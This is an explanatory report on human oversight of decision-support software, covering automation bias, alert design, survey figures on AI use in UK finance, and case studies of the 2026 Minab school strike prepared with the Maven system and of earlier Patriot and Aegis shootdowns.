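# Augmented intelligence in finance, defence and oil and gas: safety and oversight problems found in practice

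## What do these systems do, and what does the human check?

Augmented intelligence, also called decision support, is software that supplies specialised analysis to a person who makes the final decision. Its output might be a credit score on a loan officer's screen, a list of proposed military targets or a leak alarm in a pipeline control room. The operator is the person who receives the output and acts on it, such as a trader, analyst, officer or controller. Some of these systems learn from data, deriving their scoring from large numbers of past examples. Others apply rules or physical equations that engineers wrote by hand. This difference greatly affects how a system goes wrong, but probably has less effect on how people respond to it.

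Whether a system is augmented intelligence or automation depends on how an organisation uses the software. A bank can send a fraud model's alerts to an analyst to support a decision, or it can connect the same model directly to the card system, so that a high score automatically freezes the card.

A person can formally make a decision but in effect copy it from the machine. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), uses the term "quasi-automation" for such decisions. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still made the decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of copying, since officers would also agree with a tool that was usually right. Stronger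 evidence would come from whether they followed the tool when it was wrong. The EDPS nonetheless advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to supervise the system as if it acted alone.

### Typical uses in the three industries

In armed forces, these systems often produce target lists. Software trained on labelled images picks out vehicles, buildings or launchers in satellite and drone pictures, combines these detections with other intelligence and proposes targets, each with a location and a category. Analysts then check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target, a step called target vetting, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. The next section covers Maven, a US military system of this kind.

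Banks use credit scores and transaction alerts. A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to default, based on the repayment history of earlier borrowers. The loan officer may see it as a number, a grade or a recommendation to refuse. A transaction alert flags a payment that resembles fraud or money laundering, either because it triggers a written rule, such as one against several cash deposits just below a reporting limit, or because a machine-learning model gives it a high score. An analyst then closes or escalates the alert. Bankers use the term "model risk" for the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or wrongly used.

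Pipeline companies run leak detection, which in its classic form compares what enters the line with what leaves it and involves no machine learning. On a drilling rig, advisory software compares measurements such as the load on the drill bit, the rotation speed and the flow of drilling fluid with the values a model predicts. It then recommends settings to the driller or warns that fluid from the rock is entering the well.

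### One alarm, from sensor to log

A leak alarm is a convenient output to follow through the whole chain, because the arithmetic fits on one line. Over a set period the software computes

imbalance = volume in − volume out − change in the volume held in the pipe

and raises an alarm when the imbalance passes a threshold. Take some invented figures. In one hour the meters record 1,000 cubic metres in and 975 out, and pressure readings imply that the contents of the pipe have grown by 5. The imbalance is 20 cubic metres. With a threshold of 15, the alarm sounds.

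The source data come from meters and pressure sensors. A controller can catch a faulty meter if a second instrument, such as a tank gauge, gives a conflicting reading. If every screen in the room draws on the same faulty meter, they will all match and nobody there can see the fault.

The threshold allows for meter error. An error of half a percent in each of the two meters could produce an imbalance of about 10 cubic metres without a leak. An engineer can test the rule in advance by deliberately drawing oil off the line and checking whether the alarm sounds. The controller on shift has no known leak to compare with the alarm. If the software balances only hour by hour, a leak of 12 cubic metres an hour stays under the threshold and releases 288 cubic metres in a day without an alarm.

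The alarm may appear on the display as one line among many. A controller who opens the flow and pressure trends behind it can see whether the imbalance is growing. The controller cannot consider information that the designers left off the screen, such as an alarm from the same section on the previous shift.

The controller has to interpret the alarm. Starting a pump disturbs the pressure along the line and can produce an imbalance without a leak, a pattern that an experienced controller will recognise. But a leak that opens during a pump start can look much the same, and the data that triggered the alarm may not be enough to tell the two apart. The controller then needs evidence from outside the system, such as a pressure test with the line shut, a patrol, or a phone call from someone who smells oil.

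The controller now either stops the pumps and closes valves, or carries on. Going against a system's warning or recommendation is called an override. Designers can make the warning a soft block, which the operator can dismiss, or a hard block, which the operator cannot. If the company requires a colleague to agree to an override, that colleague may catch a hasty one. No check at this stage can undo harm that has already happened, such as an oil spill or a missile strike.

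Finally, the system logs each alarm, its time and the controller's response. Months later, a reviewer can see from the log that controllers dismissed every alarm from one section of pipe. But the log has no entry for a leak that raised no alarm, and a click on "acknowledge" does not show whether the controller examined the data or only silenced the alarm.

### Approval, supervision and review

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, question, correct or stop what a system does or recommends. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include success in their definition, judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, having a person sign off every output fails as oversight if the sign-off never changes an outcome.

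The most familiar arrangement is approval before action (human-in-the-loop), in which the system acts only after a person agrees. Under supervision (human-on-the-loop), the system runs while a person watches and can step in. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose matching the arrangement to the risk. They want approval where human judgment in real time can prevent harm, and supervision for lower-risk work, in which they include detecting financial fraud. They add human-in-command, in which people keep ultimate authority over the system's purpose. They concede that approval takes time. This makes their scheme hard to apply when a high-risk decision must be made quickly, as with an incoming missile, which may leave only seconds to decide.

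According to the HK01 news report *代理型AI席捲金融業*, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission said in 2026 that controls should fit an application's permissions and potential impact. The regulator said it would not require a person to approve each output or action.

Review afterwards catches problems that neither approval nor supervision can. Gaube and colleagues describe one form, systemic oversight, in which developers or managers watch aggregate results over days or weeks and retrain the model or change the task around it. Someone who looks at ten thousand loan applications can see that a score treats two groups of applicants differently, which a loan officer handling one application at a time cannot. Gaube and colleagues also describe compliance oversight, in which staff enforce regulations and contracts, for example by ordering the retraining of a model. Waiting for aggregate evidence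 leaves the first people harmed by an error unprotected.

### How operators err

Automation bias is relying too much on a system's output, even when other information contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where the operator does nothing because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, where the operator follows wrong advice. Simple software can cause this bias too. The paper gives the example of the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system involved no AI but led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. People who relied on the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was faulty.

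The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions attributed to an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly. Experienced radiologists were also affected.

Operators also ignore correct advice, which Kahn and colleagues describe as a bias against the automation. One cause is alert fatigue, which means responding less to alerts because there are many and most are false alarms (alerts for a condition that is absent). When precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is low, dismissing the next alert is usually the right decision (the arithmetic is in the section on bank alerts), so experience reinforces the habit until an operator dismisses a correct alert. Training that warns staff against trusting the machine may reduce automation bias but also encourage them to dismiss correct alerts.

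### What an effective check needs

To catch errors, an operator needs time, information independent of the system, competence and the authority to refuse. Gaube and colleagues propose a similar list. They treat monitoring as signal detection, asking whether signs of trouble are available and whether the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. They then ask whether the overseer is able to act and whether any intervention is feasible. They based the list on earlier research and a 2025 seminar, and tried the resulting template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This makes it a reasonable checklist but does not establish how much each item contributes.

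An analyst who must clear 200 alerts in an eight-hour shift has an average of 2.4 minutes for each, though some need hours. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a system's output quickly. People are also bad at staying vigilant during long periods when nothing happens.

Giving reviewers independent information is harder. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it can notice that the two do not match, but not that the data are false. The EDPS recommends that systems show a confidence score and, where they make the decision themselves, a rationale. These can help an operator decide where to look, but they are not independent because they come from the system under review. Gaube and colleagues also note that explanations do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention.

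Competence requires knowing both the work and how the particular system tends to fail at it. A good credit officer may understand lending without knowing the system's typical failures. The EDPS observes that operators who feel unqualified to judge a complex output tend to defer to it.

People with formal authority to override a system may be unwilling or unable to use it. The EDPS points out that an operator may avoid overriding the machine for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for financial firms, described firms that had deployed AI tools before setting up governance. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or to challenge a decision, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Gaube and colleagues warn of the extreme case, in which the overseer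 is responsible for preventing harm but has no real means of doing so.

### How common the arrangement is

In finance, 86% of the 196 firms that responded to the fourth Bank of England and FCA survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), use AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The previous edition of the survey (2024) put the share at 75%, up from 58% in 2022. The trend is less certain than these figures suggest because the mix of respondents and the questions changed. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

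The more detailed answers come from 105 firms and concern AI agents, programs that can carry out a task over several steps. DIGIT gives the shares by degree of autonomy:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement in real time | 2% |

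The categories overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. The 2% amounts to about two firms. The 46% deserves as much attention, because an agent that acts within preset rules, however narrow, is no longer augmented intelligence. Firms are holding back on the most sensitive work. At most 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within the coming year. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

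How well a firm understands an AI system bears directly on whether the human check can work. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers.

Legal 500 reports that bought systems make up 53% of the ones that firms rate as highly material, and that 81% of firms rely on the supplier's assurances and the contract for these systems. Human approval before deployment is common, but only around half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring or periodic review.

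A worldwide survey of 300 banking leaders by the software companies SAS and Microsoft and the research firm FT Longitude had similar results. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that 299 of the 300 banks surveyed use AI in credit and risk decisions, and that 42% have no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses preset limits. SAS and Microsoft sell products in this market, which is a reason for some caution about the figures. None of these surveys measures use in armed forces or in oil and gas companies.

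### Which cases follow

Each case in the following sections has a public record, a person somewhere in the decision, and a documented failure or formal review. Several involve rule-based software that is decades old, because accident investigators and courts have documented those events in far more detail than most recent ones. An operator who quietly corrects a bad recommendation rarely prompts an inquiry, and armed forces and companies keep many failures private. The cases can therefore show how a check broke down, but they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

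## How did a strike prepared with Maven hit a school in Minab?

The Maven Smart System is decision-support software that the US company Palantir makes for the American armed forces. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used it to prepare targets for the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the first day, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The US target records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces.

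Reported death tolls differ. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, from Straight Arrow News, cites Iranian state media's count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, and Amnesty International's count of 156 dead, including 120 children.

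Almost everything known about the decisions behind the strike comes from unnamed officials. Bloomberg interviewed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who said they could not share everything they knew. More than two dozen other people gave Bloomberg background or described how targeting works. CNN relied mainly on three sources familiar with the targeting decisions. Many other outlets repeat these two accounts, so a claim that appears in ten articles may still have one origin.

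### Between the intelligence and the reviewers

Maven combines more than 150 data inputs into a single picture, from which its users can plan and coordinate operations. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on it to identify the highest-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. (Maven also gives its users a language model, Claude, which a later section covers.)

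The armed forces call the steps that end in a strike the "kill chain". Traditionally, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (staff who develop targets and match weapons to them), lawyers, commanders and launch crews each take part. Maven now comes after the first intelligence inputs and before the later reviews, so a lawyer or commander reviews a target that the software has already processed.

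In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, including working out how each one served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes by speeding up sorting and matching. Those steps don't establish whether the record of a building is still accurate, and the faster process left less time in which someone might have checked.

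Suppose planners want to cripple the IRGC's navy, and a record describes a site as an IRGC naval facility. Software that ranks targets by their value to that aim should put the site near the top. If the record is wrong, the strike can be a disaster even if the software ranks the site correctly from the data it has.

The accuracy tests published in Maven's early years measured how well its software recognised objects such as tanks in images. None of the accounts of Minab describes a misread image of that kind. The mistake was in a written record years older than the attack, so the tests are mainly of historical interest here.

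### How the record went out of date

The Pentagon keeps its official target data in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s. Analysts enter most of the data by hand, and the system does not learn from it. Its planned successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), uses AI. According to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of CNN's reporting, MARS entered operational use at the start of 2026, but the full changeover is years late and the official data still depend on MIDB.

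Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the IRGC base as parts of one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The Los Angeles Times reports that the walls and entrances were completed in about 2017. The site operated openly as a school, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one. The Decoder adds that some target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s were already 10 or 20 years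 old. Outdated target data were therefore a problem before the Pentagon relied on Maven, and a strike planned entirely by hand could have used the same bad record.

In July 2026 Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that the military should remove it (Kaine, 2026, *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes*). The press accounts describe only the analyst's remarks about physical changes to a site, and a reader would still have had to infer from them that the site was no longer military. Kaine also asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target. A good answer would need to say who receives the report and who must act on it, because an analyst who logs an observation in the wrong system may reasonably believe that the job is done.

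Accounts differ on how old the evidence was. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images of that age would date from about 2019, when the walls were up and the playground had its markings. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence, including the information on the IRGC site beside the school, was more than ten years old, which would place it before the fence was built.

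Both could be true if the written record was older than the image on file. The age in the New York Times report may also be approximate. Or the image may have shown the walls, but nobody recognised what they meant. In that case, a newer photograph would not have been enough unless someone had also looked at it and asked whether the site was still military.

### The last days of February

In the final days before the war, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Pentagon officials had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the IRGC's naval division was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day.

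American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate gives an idea of how many records the staff had to get right at the same time, though not of how long anyone spent on each target, because much of the preparation came earlier. CNN's sources said analysts were rushing to update data on thousands of targets and did not finish before the bombing began.

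Analysts started with what they called higher-tier targets, mostly mobile targets and those that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. They had mostly updated the records for these targets by the time the war began. Fixed sites were a lower priority because they do not move.

This order makes sense if the main worry is that a target will no longer be where the record says. A missile launcher's recorded position can be out of date within hours, while a building's coordinates stay correct for decades. At Minab the building was where the record placed it, but its use had changed. Ranking records by mobility leaves errors of that kind until last. Ranking them by danger to American forces does the same, since a school is no threat to anyone. An order based on the risk to civilians would perhaps have started with old records of buildings in or beside towns.

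Several of CNN's sources said that senior Pentagon leaders pushed officers to supply targets quickly, both just before the war and during it. One source said Centcom's leadership did not resist this pressure.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

Two of CNN's sources said that the target databases, MIDB and MARS, clearly indicated that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. The system used to develop targets displayed messages that the information was years old and needed another check. A senior officer had to approve such a target before it could go on the strike list.

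This was a soft block in the previous section's terms, except that only a senior person could dismiss it. CNN's sources said senior commanders dismissed it and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision directly contributed to the error. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this account, and Centcom declined to comment because of the investigation.

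Making a senior officer responsible for the override should stop people from dismissing the warning casually, but this requirement is weaker when those who can approve the override are also under pressure to produce targets. A reviewer with no stake in the number of targets would have had less reason to approve it.

The warning could show an officer that a record was old, but not whether it had become wrong. In an invented example, 99 of every 100 outdated records still describe a military site correctly. An officer who approved 1,000 of them would approve ten strikes on something else. Each approval would look safe on its own, and the ten errors would be visible only to someone who considered the whole list.

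By CNN's account these alarms were true, so alert fatigue does not describe the case very well. The commanders seem to have accepted that the data were old and gone ahead for speed. (The later section on trading systems describes another case of dismissed warnings, at Citigroup.) A hard block would have prevented strikes on any target with an old record until someone rechecked it. That would have protected the school, but it would also have shortened the first day's target list, probably by a lot. Commanders who wanted a massive opening strike would have had a strong reason to remove the block.

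### The reviews that did not happen

Target vetting, which seems the obvious step for catching an outdated classification, was optional, according to The Decoder. *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a Guardian article by Lowell, reports that a target can also stay in the database without another review until planners consider striking it. The most important review may therefore fall in the busiest days before a war, when thousands of other records also need review.

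A recent satellite image would have been strong evidence that the site was a school. Antena 3 reports that images from December 2025, about two months before the strike, showed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the schoolyard. Such an image is independent of the old record, so it can reveal an error in it, just as a second instrument can reveal a faulty meter on a pipeline.

There may have been time for a quick check of each target. As an illustration, if an analyst needed 30 minutes to compare a recent image with the record, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. The real figures are not public, and a full check of a difficult site would take far longer. But a quick look for signs of civilian use is a much smaller job than a complete reassessment, and the signs at Minab were large enough to see in commercial satellite pictures.

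Another possible check was to ask an ally. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had discussed or cross-checked this target with the Israeli military. A check with Israel may not have helped, since it is unknown whether Israel had better information about the site.

Civilian-harm specialists did not review the site either. These specialists map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess whether civilians are present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The Biden administration had built up this work after a misidentification led to a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. The specialists' review had become routine, though it was never mandatory. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) lists other recent improvements, including using several intelligence sources and confirming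 that a target was a lawful military objective before approving a strike.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these units before the war. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut staff across several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. CNN's sources said that he also removed civilian-protection specialists from the teams that develop targets. Straight Arrow News reports that Centcom later refilled a few positions.

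The staffing cuts are only part of the explanation. The one remaining specialist could not have reviewed 1,000 targets, but even ten would not have seen the Minab site, because the military had also decided not to involve the group in planning and operations. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the site. A review that relied on the same database might have missed the school, but one that mapped the neighbourhood from other sources would have had a good chance of finding it, because the school operated openly.

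The later reviewers had the same problem. A lawyer who reads that a site is an IRGC naval facility has grounds to call it a lawful target, and a commander has grounds to call it a useful one. The launch crew can confirm that it has the correct coordinates for the site. Each of them could work carefully and still pass the error on, because having many reviewers offers little protection when they all work from the same wrong record.

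### Did staff rely too much on Maven?

The officials involved in the investigation said some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some expected it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is not clear why they expected this.

If the officials are right, this was automation bias in the form of an error of omission. The operators seem to have been reassured because no alarm went off. That can be reasonable when a working alarm exists, but this software may not have had one.

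A Palantir spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and said nothing showed that the company's software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

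Palantir's statement may be correct about the contract, but the safety problem remains, because a contract can make the government responsible for checking the data while the officers using the software believe the software checks it. Several former senior US military officials now work for Palantir, and some of them keep the software running at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone from the company knew of the staff's belief or tried to correct it.

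After the strike, Palantir built a checking function into Maven. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it reviews the underlying intelligence again, looks for reasons to disqualify a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies. This is one unnamed person's account, and it includes no figures for how many bad records the function finds or misses, or how often it raises a false alarm.

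The function could help a great deal if it can read the right sources. The 2019 note was in a tool with no link to the target database, and the function will not find the contradiction if it cannot reach such notes. The function also gives staff more reason to expect warnings from Maven, so an error it misses may now get through more easily. Its addition suggests that at least some of the checking staff had expected from Maven was technically possible, but does not prove that Palantir was at fault for leaving it out, since companies often improve a product after an accident.

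The first press reports emphasised AI much less. On 11 March 2026, The New York Times (2026) reported the military investigation's preliminary finding that Centcom officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. Officials thought human error was the likely cause and new technology an unlikely one.

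These accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because overreliance on AI is itself a human error. The March reports explain where the false information came from, and nothing since then suggests that Maven generated it. The later finding concerns why nobody caught the error. People failed to correct the database and relied on the software for a check it apparently did not do.

It is unclear how Bloomberg's account fits with CNN's. Officials told Bloomberg that staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence, while sources told CNN that the databases did flag it and that senior commanders went ahead. If everyone saw the warnings, it is hard to see how anyone could have relied on Maven to provide them.

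The two accounts may concern different people. A senior officer could have dismissed the warning early on, and staff at later stages could then have seen an approved target in Maven with no sign of the earlier doubt. That would fit both sets of sources, but it is a guess. The public accounts do not establish whether the warnings in the databases appeared on Maven's screens. If the warnings were lost on the way into Maven, engineers could change the system to show them to every later reviewer, but if reviewers saw them and continued anyway, more warnings would achieve little.

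The evidence that Maven contributed is therefore weaker than the evidence about the old record. To show that overreliance made a difference, investigators would need an example of someone who skipped or shortened a check because they trusted the software. In the published accounts, the officials described the expectation but did not identify a particular check that someone dropped because of it. Maven contributed more clearly by speeding up the process, since it allowed people to assemble a very large target list in very little time. But people ordered a strike on that scale and decided to continue with records that nobody had updated.

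### What the investigations have found

The United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed in its duty to do "everything feasible to verify" that the building was a military target, and described this failure as worse than negligence. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a strike on Lamerd the same day that killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

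The US Department of Defense declined to comment on the mission's report. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly dismissed the UN Human Rights Council and said Iran was the only party in the conflict that had committed war crimes.

The mission's standard of what was feasible fits the technical evidence quite well. Commercial images showed walls, playground markings and a separate entrance, and an American analyst had noticed changes at the site seven years earlier, so finding the error did not require secret information or a new kind of software.

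The Pentagon began its own review quickly. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible. The military normally studies a strike in a three-stage "battle damage assessment". The first two stages, which cover basic questions such as whether the missile hit its intended target, were complete within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, for CNN, that nobody had ordered the third stage as of early July.

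A US official told CNN that the separate internal investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Another CNN source said that both could have gone ahead. The third stage would not have decided who was at fault, but it could have provided evidence. CNN's sources said that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. The sources thought that this information could have helped commanders, who were still launching strikes on Iran, avoid similar mistakes.

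A general from outside Centcom led the internal investigation and submitted an initial report in April, which Centcom then kept. The US official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, which needed further examination. This explanation is plausible given the database's history, though the officials cited by Bloomberg said the report had been all but complete for several months.

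By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that the timing was not final. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion, and a Senate draft also seeks its release. Because the House deadline starts only at completion, the Pentagon can delay it by continuing to describe the investigation as ongoing.

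Centcom held a symposium on reducing civilian harm that month, with technical experts and some foreign allies. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had told Congress earlier in the year that the command was working to improve on this.

As of 22 November 2026, there was still no official explanation of what caused the strike, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news digest from 72news.ru that draws on The Atlantic. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, outsiders cannot check the unnamed officials' accounts against the database records, the logs of who approved the warnings, or what the staff using Maven saw on their screens.

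## How have soldiers checked machine-classified targets in earlier cases?

Official investigators have published findings on three cases before Minab in which the crew of an air-defence system shot down the wrong aircraft. Two involved the US Army's Patriot missile system in 2003. The third involved the US Navy's Aegis system in 1988, and the record of that case includes almost second-by-second data from the ship. Both systems used criteria that people had written in advance, rather than learning from data. Israel's Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, reportedly did learn from data, but most of the evidence on how officers checked its output comes from anonymous witnesses.

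### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies them, and its crew can fire missiles at those that appear as threats. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters such as the battery's. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry that reconstructed the decision to fire.

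The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery queried the object through identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a radio signal, but received no answer. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence against an anti-radiation missile, and they had about one minute to decide.

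The criteria for the symbol were very broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight profile matched them as the aircraft began its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The computer already counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the IFF query was not an independent check on its classification. A missing reply can also mean that a friendly aircraft's equipment is broken. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, with no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested the IFF before the engines started, but the Board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight.

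The battery had working equipment for the encrypted form of IFF but had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. A power failure might have disabled both forms, but the Board still judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

The rest of the air-defence network was a better source of independent information, but the crew had limited access to it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

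If the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they could not know that, and a delay might have killed them if the Tornado had been a real missile. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The Board found that the soldiers were fully trained, although The Register (2004) quoted a description of them as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology. The Board also found that their training had concentrated on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms, so more of the same training would not have fixed the problem. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Board listed eight contributory factors, including the route that planners gave the Tornado and misleading instructions on flying without IFF, so changing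 the battery alone would not have been enough either.

Eleven days after the Tornado's loss, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Much less is public about the decision to fire in this case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, published a short summary of its review of Patriot and kept the full report classified. A garbled sentence in the summary suggests that the computer misclassified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Since the Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, the F/A-18 was probably the one classified as a ballistic missile. The summary does not describe what the crew saw or how long they had to decide, and it warns that the data were often insufficient to establish exact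 causes.

The summary is more useful on why errors were likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. With 60 Patriot units in the field, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

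If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms over the month alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been about friendly aircraft. It could still have classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly, and an officer who heard only that figure might see little reason to question a warning.

The Board's members found three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed this, and the members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Data did not flow well between the different air-defence systems. Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training to trust its software, suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

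They recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final decision, so extra control would have helped them little without better information. Patriot also did well at its main job, defending against ballistic missiles. The Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Any change that made crews slower to fire would have risked some of that protection.

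### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined radar tracking, displays and missile control. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and his superiors' comments. His team could compare the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

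The first mistake was about the aircraft's identity. The airliner transmitted an IFF code in Mode III, which civil aircraft use and military aircraft can also use. Early in the flight, the sailor responsible for identification saw a brief reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He reported a possible F-14.

The Mode II reply probably came from a different aircraft. The sailor's IFF equipment read replies from a selected distance. He set it on the airport as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. On his display, the selected symbol moved with the airliner, but the equipment was still reading replies from the airport. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals further than normal, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code. The main Aegis data never linked a Mode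 II reply to the airliner.

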